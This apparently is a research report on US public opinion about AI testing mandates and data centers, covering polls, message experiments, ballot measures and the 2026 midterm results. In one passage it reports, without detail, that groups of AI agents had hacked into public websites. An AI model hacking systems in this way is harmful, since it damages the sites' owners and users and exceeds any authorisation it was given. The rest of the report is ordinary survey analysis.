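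No pollster seems to have put AI testing itself on a list of voters' priorities. Pew and Gallup don't count it separately either, and if all answers about technology amount to 2%, the share who were thinking of testing must be smaller. That small share is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because people name broad subjects and hardly ever name particular rules. Almost nobody would say that the approval of new drugs is the country's most important problem, yet a candidate who proposed to abolish it would probably be in serious trouble. The comparison is imperfect because drug approval already exists and people would notice losing it, while Congress has never passed an AI testing mandate.

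### Has AI become more important to voters since 2023?

No single poll seems to have tracked AI's rank from 2023 to late 2026, so any account of the trend has to combine answers to different questions.

In the Rethink Priorities survey of April 2023, 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Another 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. In the same survey, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices, and 21% did not. Most Americans therefore supported something like a testing mandate when most of them worried little about AI. Large majorities in support of such regulation in later polls don't, on their own, show that the issue has become more important to people.

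Blue Rose's slides from March 2026 rank AI 29th out of 39 issues, but also show that its importance had grown more than that of any other issue over the previous year. An issue that starts near the bottom has a lot of room to rise, however. In Gallup's polling, the share of workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%, according to Saad.

Pollsters have started to take AI more seriously. Navigator added it to its list of priorities in May 2026, after leaving it off in four earlier surveys going back to February 2025. In July, Pew included it among the economic issues and party policies it regularly asks about. When Pew asked registered voters by phone in June 2018 what they wanted candidates to talk about, too few mentioned technology for it to appear among more than two dozen categories. Compared with that result, 2% is an increase, but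 a small one for eight years in which AI went from a specialist subject to something that more than half of voters use every week, according to Harbath.

Gallup's monthly question is the best repeated measure of how AI ranks in 2026, and its results for AI are nearly flat. One reason is that an issue's rank depends on how much people care about other issues, and some other concerns grew quickly. Between January and July, the share of adults who told Pew they were very concerned about gas prices rose from 34% to 56%, mostly because of the war with Iran. Gallup's respondents were living through the same war and price increases, so AI could have gained a good deal of attention over the year without becoming the first thing people mentioned.

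### The September warnings

In early September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. The warnings revived interest in several AI bills within a week, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on theirs. They cited recent cases in which groups of AI agents had hacked into public websites, and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

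Republican leaders pushed back against the warning. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress should not smother innovation, and he signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day. President Trump wrote the next day that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". Voters heard the warning from people inside the industry and the president's dismissal within about a week, less than two months before an election.

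The episode is an unusually good test of whether news about AI risk can make voters care more about it, because the date is clear and Gallup asked its question before and after. Gallup's technology category stayed at 1% in August, September and October. The September survey may have included interviews from both before and after the warnings, if Gallup kept to a schedule like July's, when it interviewed people from the 1st to the 19th. October is the better measurement because its interviews all came after the warnings.

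Other polls from the weeks before the election had similar results. The economy was still the top voting issue in Pew's survey of late September and early October. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's ratings in late October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI. None of these polls repeated an identical question about AI from before September, so they can't show whether its importance to voters changed. They do rule out a surge large enough to make it a leading issue.

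Gallup's polling could have missed a smaller effect. Gallup reports whole percentages, so a rise from 0.6% to 1.4% would not appear, because both round to 1%, even though AI's share would have more than doubled. The warnings might also have moved AI from tenth place to third in many people's minds, or made people who already worried about it more determined. A question that asks for the single most important problem would miss both changes.

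Open-ended questions can pick up a new concern quickly after something terrible has happened. In June 1998, 3% of registered voters told Pew that they wanted to hear candidates talk about foreign policy or terrorism. In June 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks, 26% did. The share naming guns rose from less than 1% in 2006 to 8% in June 2018, four months after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The September warnings about AI, however, were about what might happen. The hacking that Hawley and Blumenthal mentioned was real, but most voters had probably not felt any effect from it.

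The warnings probably mattered a good deal in Washington but did little to change the public's priorities, much like the anti-communist hearings of the 1950s. Lawmakers who want a testing mandate therefore shouldn't count on further warnings to make it a priority for voters, though a serious accident might.

### Who puts AI near the top?

Hardly any poll can show directly which groups are most likely to name AI, because so few respondents name it at all. About 36 people did in Pew's survey, which is too few to divide by age or education, since a group with only ten of them would appear to make up more than a quarter of the total. At that rate, about 2%, a pollster would need to interview 20,000 people to find 400 who name AI. Gallup could combine several years of its surveys, but AI has changed so much in that time that respondents in the first and last years would hardly be talking about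 the same thing.

The next best evidence comes from survey questions that ask large numbers of people how concerned they are about AI. The answers don't show how people rank AI against other issues, so they can only suggest which groups an issue public might come from.

Age has no consistent effect on attitudes to AI. When Blue Rose asked 8,559 people about the future development of AI in January 2026, those aged 18 to 34 were optimistic by 47% to 36%, while those 65 and over were pessimistic by 44% to 41%. Similarly, older voters in the Fox News poll from May were more likely to call AI regulation urgent. In 2023, however, Rethink Priorities found that younger adults were more likely to think that AI could cause human extinction, even though the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause in AI research. Older people seem more willing to support restrictions, even though younger people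 seem more likely to believe in the most extreme danger.

Education makes even less difference. In the January survey, white people with a college degree were optimistic by 46% to 44%, and white people without one were pessimistic by 43% to 41%. Rethink Priorities found that people with no education beyond high school were slightly more likely not to worry about AI at all. Sex matters somewhat more. In the Blue Rose survey, men were optimistic by 48% to 39% and women were pessimistic by 43% to 40%. In 2023, women were also more supportive than men of a pause and of a federal regulator.

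Question wording affected the answers far more than gender, age or college education did. When Blue Rose asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, only 18% were, a difference of 26 points. A single poll is therefore weak evidence of what kind of person the typical AI voter is.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on which aspect of AI a poll covers. Daniller and colleagues found that Democrats are somewhat more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but that this gap is smaller than the gaps on unemployment and the cost of healthcare. The gap is wide on data centers, where Kiley and colleagues report that 75% of Democratic voters dislike officials who support building them nearby, compared with 44% of Republican voters. Still, only 14% of Republicans like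 such officials.

Blue Rose also asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even at the expense of tech companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world. Harris voters chose helping workers by 67% to 15%, and Trump voters by 50% to 24%. In 2023, by contrast, more Republicans (6%) than Democrats (3%) picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. This was probably because so many Democrats chose climate change, not because Republicans were more afraid of AI.

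Neither party has a clear advantage on AI policy. In Pew's July survey (Daniller et al.), 23% of adults agreed with the Republicans on the issue, 22% agreed with the Democrats, and 51% agreed with neither. On each of the other eleven policy areas in the survey, no more than 33% agreed with neither party. Many voters who did put AI first would therefore have had no obvious party to vote for.

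## Does a candidate's stand on AI testing change votes?

No published poll or experiment seems to have measured whether voters would switch candidates over AI testing. The closest good evidence comes from randomized tests of campaign messages on other AI issues, in which the best messages raised support by almost two percentage points right after people read them. A real campaign would probably have a smaller effect. Polls that ask people what would change their vote produce much larger numbers, but the answers mostly reflect whether people like the policy.

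### What people say they would do

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group leading a campaign against the ban, then had the polling firm Echelon Insights ask 1,022 voters about it. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 52% said the ban made them less likely to support the budget bill, while 15% said more likely.

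The question was about a bill, not a candidate, and AI was a small part of that bill. A Democrat who already opposed the bill because of its Medicaid cuts could hardly become less likely to support it, but would naturally answer "less likely" if she also disliked the ban. In the same poll, 59% opposed the ban itself, so the 52% may largely reflect that same opposition.

In November 2025, Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters how they would react if their member of Congress supported a bill to block state AI laws. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows that 46% said they would be less likely to vote for the member, 30% said more likely, and 25% were not sure. Just before that question, 52% had said that states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% that they should not. The 16-point gap on the vote was close to the 17-point gap on the policy.

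Taken literally, these answers mean that about three-quarters of likely voters would let this one bill affect their vote. That is hard to believe when only 3% of voters in NBC's poll put even AI data centers first. Demand Progress also didn't offer "no difference" as an answer, so people whose vote was already settled had to say the bill would sway them one way or the other, or that they were not sure.

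Party loyalty affects the answers too. Among Democrats, 47% said they would be less likely to vote for a member who supported the bill. When Demand Progress then told Democrats that Donald Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, and asked about a Democratic member who supported it, 61% said they would be less likely to support the member. The bill was the same, so the extra 14 points probably came from feelings about Trump, or about Democrats who side with him.

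Pollsters who ask about AI testing have mostly asked only whether people approve of it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists 35 questions from its June poll, and none is about whether a candidate's position would affect people's votes. A question about voting would have been even more useful in the institute's January survey of toss-up House districts, but that survey didn't include one either. It found that 76% of those voters supported a bill to require tests before release and 10% opposed it, according to the institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies also reported only approval from its May poll.

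If a pollster did ask the question, roughly 70% of respondents would probably say that a candidate's support for testing made them more likely to vote for that candidate, and 10% to 15% would say less likely. Those are about the shares that support and oppose the policy itself, so a candidate would learn almost nothing new from the poll.

### Why the answers are unreliable

A "more likely to vote" question requires people to compare how they would vote if they knew the candidate's position with how they would vote if they didn't. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that many people instead say how they feel about the candidate or policy, which is called response substitution. They found nearly 200 questions of this general type in polls from 2017 and 2018, and the largest group was about candidates' positions.

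One of their examples is Roy Moore, a Republican who ran for the Senate in Alabama in 2017 and faced allegations of sexual misconduct against underage girls. In a poll of 575 registered voters, 29% said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Most of them presumably meant that they would vote for him anyway, not that they liked him better for being accused.

Graham and Coppock tested the problem using the case of Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. They asked one group whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him against a moderate Democrat. Among Democrats, 87% said it made them less likely to, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Taken at face value, those answers suggest that the accusation cost Cornish support mainly among Democrats.

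The researchers then ran a randomized experiment. Some people saw a profile of Cornish that included the accusation, others saw one that left it out, and everyone rated how likely they were to support him on a seven-point scale. The accusation lowered his rating among Republicans by 2.01 points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true drop was probably between 1.4 and 2.7 points. Among Democrats the difference was 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.32. Few Democrats would have voted for him anyway, so he had little support to lose among them.

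In Graham and Coppock (2021), "more likely" answers pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects some details but confirms that count. Chance probably explains some of the mismatches, because one study had only 417 participants, split by party and type of question.

The case most like AI testing involved an Arizona Republican who wanted more charter schools. When asked directly, 54% of Republicans said this made them more likely to support him. In a second group, who were first asked how likely they were to support him overall, the figure was 40%. The two groups had only 37 and 47 people, so this drop could be due to chance. But across all the subjects in these tests, asking about overall support first reduced the share who reported any change by 10 points, with a standard error of 2.

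Pollsters could get better answers by asking two simpler questions. Suppose a pollster tells Pat, the bookkeeper in Michigan, that one House candidate would require AI testing and the other would not, then asks how she would vote and how she would have voted without knowing this. Pat names her own party's candidate both times, so the pollster records no effect. Graham and Coppock call this the counterfactual format, and it got the direction of the effect wrong in 3 of the 20 comparisons. It is still imperfect. Democrats in the Cornish study reported a drop of about half a point that did not appear in the experiment. But it would add only one question to a poll and be much more useful than another "more likely" question.

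### Experiments with candidates and policies

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to an experiment on candidates. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, in a national sample and in larger samples from six states. Each person read about a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district who had one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centers. They chose the party and position at random and asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

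Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, among both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters. It did not hurt Republican candidates elsewhere, and Republican voters in the most Democratic states favored Republican candidates who took this position.

Because the positions were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that people respond better to a candidate who supports liability than to one who would limit state laws. It is weak evidence that they would change their votes, because everyone still answered a "more likely" question, nobody saw an opposing candidate, and no group read about a candidate without a position on AI. Toscano and Stone advise some skepticism when people say they would switch votes, yet they also conclude that voters will vote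 against candidates over AI, which is a stronger claim than their design supports. Their finding about Republican states may matter most in primaries, where a Republican can vote against an incumbent without voting for a Democrat.

A conjoint experiment avoids the "more likely" question by having people choose between two options. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Participants compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. A proposal could put safety or innovation first, give authority to governments or companies, and apply nationally or internationally.

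People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. The preference for safety was statistically significant in every country surveyed except China, and the United States was among the three countries where it was strongest. The 12-point gap means people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. Those figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same priority, so when the priorities differed, the safety proposal must have won a little over 60% of the time.

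That margin is much narrower than the one in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, where voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. This is partly because Lundgren and Tallberg offered a choice between two kinds of regulation, and people rated even the less popular kinds fairly well. Some participants also probably chose carelessly, which pulls any result toward 50–50.

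The experiment shows that safety matters a good deal when people compare AI policies, but not whether AI policy matters when they compare candidates. These proposals weren't attached to a candidate or party, so nobody had to give up a preferred position on abortion or health insurance to get safer AI. None of the proposals mentioned testing, either.

Attaching a party to a policy can divide people who might otherwise agree. The liberal think tank Center for American Progress (2026) asked about two plans to stop data centers from raising electricity prices. When "some Democrats" proposed making AI companies pay the full cost of their power, 97% of Harris voters and 42% of Trump voters supported the plan. When "some Republicans" proposed that the companies voluntarily build their own power stations, 17% of Harris voters and 93% of Trump voters did. The first plan was compulsory and the second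 voluntary, which must explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Testing has 72% support in both parties when no party is named. Some of that agreement could disappear in an election, where each candidate who supports testing belongs to a party.

Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment that isolates the effect of a candidate's position on AI testing. They could recruit 3,000 likely voters in competitive districts and give each of them five contests between an invented Democrat and an invented Republican. Each candidate's age, occupation and positions on abortion, health insurance, immigration and AI testing would vary at random. A candidate might favor requiring testing before release, favor keeping it voluntary, oppose any government role, or state no position.

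This would produce 30,000 candidate profiles, 7,500 for each position on testing. The estimated effect of supporting required rather than voluntary testing would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a three-point effect fairly reliably. That comparison would be the most useful because voluntary testing is current policy and an easy position for an opponent to take. But the experiment would probably exaggerate the effect in a real race, since every participant would read where both candidates stood.

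### Tests of campaign messages

In a randomized message test, researchers show a message to some people and not to others, then ask everyone how they would vote. The difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of the message, so respondents don't have to guess whether it changed their minds.

The Center for American Progress published results for seven Democratic messages about electricity bills. The messages raised the Democratic vote for the House by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points. One that gained 1.2 points ranked at the 50th percentile, presumably among messages tested the same way. A message about AI testing would probably not gain more than these did, because electricity bills affect nearly everyone and the messages promised households $900 in savings over four years.

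Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with the climate coalition America Is All In, reports results on AI messages written for candidates for governor.

| Message | Gain in support (points) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Require human oversight of decisions on healthcare, jobs and legal rights | 1.9 | 95th |
| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 | 92nd |
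| Require consent and payment for artists' work | 1.3 | 69th |
| Protect children from unsafe AI products | 1.3 | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and technology billionaires over data centers | 0.6 | 30th |
| Oppose data centers that shift costs onto communities | 0.6 | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | 0.4 | 20th |

Neither organization published sample sizes or margins of error with these results, so small differences between messages mean little. Data centers have caused some of the strongest public anger about AI, yet the messages about them did worse than those about scams or children. This may be because both data center messages attacked powerful companies, and one also attacked Trump, in terms voters had probably heard many times before. Blue Rose Research attributed the messages' weak results to abstract ideas such as fairness and corruption.

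None of the messages was about testing frontier models. The two best messages, like testing, promised safeguards against misuse of AI, but they described harms that are easy to picture, such as a machine denying someone healthcare or a scammer using a fake voice to trick a grandparent. A message about "pre-deployment evaluation" would probably do badly. One about checking whether an AI model can shut down a hospital's computers might do as well as the message about scams, but that is an untested guess.

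Blue Rose Research also combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026, and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The example it gave warned of mass unemployment and promised a guaranteed job, healthcare and protection from losing one's home, with corporations and billionaires paying for it. This is weak evidence that supporting AI testing would win votes, because a safety test offers viewers nothing comparable.

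Persuasion is also unusually easy in message tests, because people see the whole message and answer almost immediately, before an opponent can reply or the effect can fade. Real voters may never see such a message. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that most advertisements from AI super PACs do not mention AI.

### How many votes could testing move?

A rough calculation, based entirely on assumed inputs, shows how much support for testing could matter in a House race. Suppose that 300,000 people vote and 3% of them, or 9,000, rank AI testing as their most important issue. Suppose also that a third of those, or 3,000, are open to voting for either party and would otherwise split evenly. If one candidate supports a testing mandate, the other opposes it, and these 3,000 voters split 80–20 for the supporter, the supporter gets 2,400 of their votes and the opponent gets 600. That shifts the margin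 by 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percentage points.

The shift is the share of voters who rank testing first (3% in this example), multiplied by the share of those who are open to persuasion (⅓) and by the winning candidate's lead among those persuadable voters (60%), which gives 0.6%. The next table shows the shift for other values.

| Rank testing first | Open to persuasion | How they split | Shift in margin (votes) | Shift in margin (points) |
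|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | One third | 80–20 | 1,800 | 0.6 |
| 1% | One third | 80–20 | 600 | 0.2 |
| 3% | One third | 60–40 | 600 | 0.2 |
| 3% | Two thirds | 80–20 | 3,600 | 1.2 |
| 10% | One third | 80–20 | 6,000 | 2.0 |
| 10% | One half | 90–10 | 12,000 | 4.0 |

The first row's estimate is probably too high at present. Pew's 2% covered technology of every kind, so 1% or less is more plausible for AI testing. An 80–20 split also requires voters to know where the candidates stand. If only 40% of the 3,000 voters know and the rest divide evenly, the shift falls from 1,800 votes to 720.

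On the other hand, the calculation ignores everyone who doesn't rank testing first, and message tests suggest that some of them can be persuaded. Suppose a message about testing gains the candidate 1.3 points among people who see it, as the one about children did. If a quarter of the 300,000 voters see it and half the effect lasts until Election Day, the candidate gains about 490 votes. If all of them come from the opponent, the margin moves by about 975 votes, or a third of a point. That is more than the shift in the table's second row, so a campaign might gain more by persuading ordinary voters a little than by looking for the few who already care most about testing.

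The share of voters who rank testing first has the most room to grow. In June, 74% of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll expected AI to become a more important political issue, though they did not necessarily expect to vote on it themselves. The share of voters who named guns reached 8% after the Parkland shooting, so 10% for AI is conceivable after a serious accident. A two-point shift would then be enough to decide a close race, but not a race in a district that one party usually wins by 20 points.

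Testing might matter more in a primary in such a district. Voters there don't have to leave their party to support the other candidate, so more of them are open to persuasion. Suppose 60,000 people vote, 3% rank testing first, two-thirds of those are persuadable, and they split 80–20. The margin moves by 720 votes, or 1.2 points. A shift of that size took 6,000 persuadable voters in the general election, but here it takes 1,200, few enough for volunteers to contact individually.

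All these figures depend on the candidates disagreeing. If a candidate who opposes a mandate sees a poll with 76% support and backs testing too, the persuadable voters go back to splitting evenly and the shift is zero. Advocates would still have gained something, because whichever candidate won would have promised to support a mandate. Their remaining worry would be whether the promise meant required tests or the voluntary kind that companies already accept.

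## How much did AI matter to voters in the 2026 midterms?

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and local voters backed limits on data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them. Nationally, more than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote, but only 1% to 3% named AI or data centers as their top issue. Most objections to data centers were about electricity bills, water, land and noise, which a requirement to test AI models would not affect. Exit pollsters do not seem to have asked about such testing.

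### What voters told pollsters

In NBC News' exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, as Lundry reports in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. In both networks' polls, 76% opposed a data center in their community. The big networks have shared a single exit poll in past elections, so the matching figures may come from the same interviews.

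The AP Voter Poll, a separate survey by the Associated Press, reached more than 100,000 voters in all 50 states (Sanders, Lodhi and Thomson-DeVeaux, *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump*, 2026). About one in four called AI data centers a crucial issue, close to NBC's 23%, and about three-quarters opposed having one in their area.

Lundry describes NBC's question as covering "AI and data centers", while CBS and Reason refer only to AI data centers. If Lundry's description is correct, some of the 56% may have had AI itself in mind, for example because they feared losing their jobs to it.

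Very few voters named AI or data centers as their top issue. In NBC's October poll, 3% chose data centers as the country's most important issue. In an OpenAI-funded TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters on October 29, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which ranked 14th of 15 issues. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

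These results are compatible with the 56%, because the exit poll let voters rate each issue separately. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters in NBC's poll, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. With the 56% for data centers, the five shares add up to 382%, so voters rated almost four of the five issues crucial or major on average.

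TrueDot also tested how much the wording of a question matters. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance could explain only four or five points of this 24-point gap. OpenAI, the poll's sponsor, had an interest in a low number, but it couldn't easily have biased a comparison between two random halves of the same sample.

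| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centers were | 56% crucial or major, including 23% crucial |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor AI data centers were | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all | 33% yes |
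| TrueDot, whole sample | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centers |
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

Even 33% is probably too high an estimate of how many votes could have changed, because some respondents were probably just expressing their dislike of data centers, as happens with "more likely to vote" questions.

AI was a secondary concern for a somewhat larger group. In TrueDot's survey, 10% wanted Washington to prioritize data centers in 2027, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, a report for Navigator Research (Boudreau 2026), found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than twice the share in December. People could name more than one priority, which probably explains why this share is higher than 3%. The increase since December is evidence that AI was a growing concern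 in 2026.

### The local ballot measures

Voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centers. The election reference site Ballotpedia counted 41 measures and found that opponents of development won 40. The day after the election, Reason reported that opponents had lost two. Lundry counted 47 measures and found that opponents won 46.

The totals differ partly because the counts had different rules. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), included measures about data centers and rules that residents wrote to stop one. Ballotpedia's list also included a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. According to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), both counts include 21 measures in Ohio, so most of the difference presumably comes from other states.

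Most of the votes were lopsided. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings that the city council had approved for a data center, although the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart months before. Alhambra, a California city of 80,000, voted 83% to lock in its ban. In Lundry's averages, support for restrictions varied by type of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
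|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a data center that seeks a tax break | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about process that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

About 260,000 people voted on these measures, whereas midterms usually draw more than 100 million voters. They also lived in places where someone had cared enough to get a measure on the ballot. Their opinions may still have been fairly typical, because 73% of them voted for restrictions and 76% of voters nationally opposed a local data center.

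Nearly all the support in polls turned into votes here, which rarely happens when people choose between candidates. A ballot measure lets a voter oppose a data center without voting against her party or her views on health insurance. About half the states let citizens put proposed laws on the ballot, so supporters of AI testing could try a statewide measure. They would need to collect far more signatures than Wilmington residents did, and AI companies would probably spend heavily against them.

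The one measure that failed in Lundry's count should worry supporters of testing because it was a lot like a testing mandate. It would have required an independent review and a public hearing before officials in Harwood, North Dakota, approved large industrial projects, and about 75% of the 430 people who voted rejected it. One small town is weak evidence, and its voters may have feared driving away other employers. But the other four process rules averaged only 57% support, and one in Sprigg Township, Ohio, passed with 53%, although residents needed it to get any say over a planned data center.

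By contrast, 87% of voters in Perry, Ohio, chose to make any very large data center seeking a tax break post a bond first. That rule also set a condition rather than a ban, but it named its target. A campaign for AI testing might therefore do better by naming the companies and dangers involved than by asking people to support a review process.

### Was it a "data center election"?

Before the election, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) described fast-growing opposition to data centers across the country, which had led President Trump to defend the industry. The day after the election, Reason argued that the vote had been about data centers. It cited the exit poll and the local measures, and noted that Trump was perhaps the only national politician who still praised data centers. Reason also acknowledged that it would be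 silly to credit one issue for such a large Democratic win. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concluded that anger over data centers had helped Democrats.

Lundry thinks the 2026 midterms were about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of the problem people could see and vote against. Just before the election, inflation led YouGov's list of top issues, 19 points ahead of jobs and the economy. Sanders and colleagues report that most voters said inflation had caused their family at least moderate hardship in the past year. They also found that young, Hispanic, Black and low-income voters had all moved toward the Democrats since 2024. High prices and an unpopular president can explain such a broad shift more easily than data centers can.

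In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts suggest instead that Republicans may have lost votes because of their ties to an unpopular AI industry. In CBS's exit poll, most voters who opposed a local data center did back Democrats. But this would have happened even if data centers had changed no votes, because 87% of Democrats opposed one, compared with 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

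Suppose, for example, that 35% of voters were Democrats, 35% were Republicans and 30% were independents. With CBS's figures for each group, 76% of these voters would oppose a local data center, the same share as in the poll. Suppose also that 95% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 5% of Republicans voted Democratic, regardless of their views on data centers. Democrats would then win 51.5% of all votes but about 57% of the votes of people who opposed data centers.

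The Ohio Senate race is the best evidence that AI mattered to voters. Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". A Republican campaign committee's memo reportedly called the issue an anchor around Husted's neck. An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centers, according to Trapnell. Brown won by about five points, and Ohio voters who opposed a local data center backed him, as CBS News (2026) reported on election night.

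But data centers would have needed an unusually large effect to decide that race. Suppose that 9% of Ohio voters ranked them first, three times the national figure, that a third of those voters were open to either candidate, and that this third split 80–20 for Brown. The issue would then have added 1.8 points to his margin. It may also have moved some voters who ranked something else first, but the total effect would have to be almost three times as large to account for his win.

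#### The advertising puzzle

Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis Dave Vorland posted on X, which Reason described. Campaign operatives from both parties had also told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were working poorly. That fits message tests by Blue Rose Research, in which such messages gained only 0.6 points.

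Reason argues that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats couldn't stand out by doing so. Events in Texas and Pennsylvania give this some support. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had once promoted his state as a global center for Google's AI data centers, but in August he paused their construction, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this an election-time ploy, and she won. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also turned against what he called irresponsible data centers.

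If both parties took the same side, though, the advertisements should have made little difference, yet the Democrats who ran them did worse than other Democrats. Campaigns may have used them in harder races, such as rural Republican districts where a developer wanted to build a data center. They may also have left less money for advertisements about prices or health insurance. A simple comparison of candidates can't separate these explanations, so it is poor evidence that the advertisements lost votes.

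Some voters did see a difference between the parties on data centers. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground districts, according to a post-election poll by Hart Research reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The advocacy group Climate Power, which commissioned the poll, said neither party had led on the issue in August. During the campaign, Democrats spent $234 million on ads that mentioned data centers, and Republicans spent $71 million.

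Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on clean energy, so it had an interest in this result. People who have just voted Democratic may also tell a pollster that Democrats are better on almost any issue. Climate Power did not publish the party's advantage on unrelated issues for comparison with the 21-point advantage on data centers. If Democrats led by 20 points on those issues too, data centers were not a special strength.

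Data centers probably helped Democrats slightly, mainly by giving voters a visible target for their anger about prices. The available evidence doesn't rule out that data centers decided a few close races, but it doesn't support the claim that they decided control of Congress.

### How much of this was about testing?

Most people who oppose data centers give reasons unrelated to what AI models can do. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). Battleground voters in Climate Power's poll blamed data centers for worsening energy prices more than they blamed anything else, including oil and gas companies and Trump.

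Electricity bills mattered less in other surveys. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling from April in which many people cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about bills. When the University of Massachusetts researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, including noise. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans in a September poll were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

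These surveys disagree about whether bills matter most, but a testing mandate would address neither bills nor noise. Jobs can be a reason to allow a data center in a town, but the AI that runs in it may take jobs elsewhere. People worried about losing jobs to AI may have chosen "harms from AI" in TrueDot's survey, along with people worried about deepfakes or chatbots, so the 15% is a generous estimate of how many had dangers like cyberattacks in mind.

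A rough calculation suggests how many votes this could involve. A third of TrueDot's respondents said candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them. If 15% of those people were mainly worried about harms from AI, they made up about 5% of all voters. If a third of that group had in mind the kinds of danger that testers look for, the share falls to less than 2%. Using the 57% from the other version of the question gives about 3%. Both figures include everyone who said the issue influenced them at all, so the number whose vote it changed must be much smaller.

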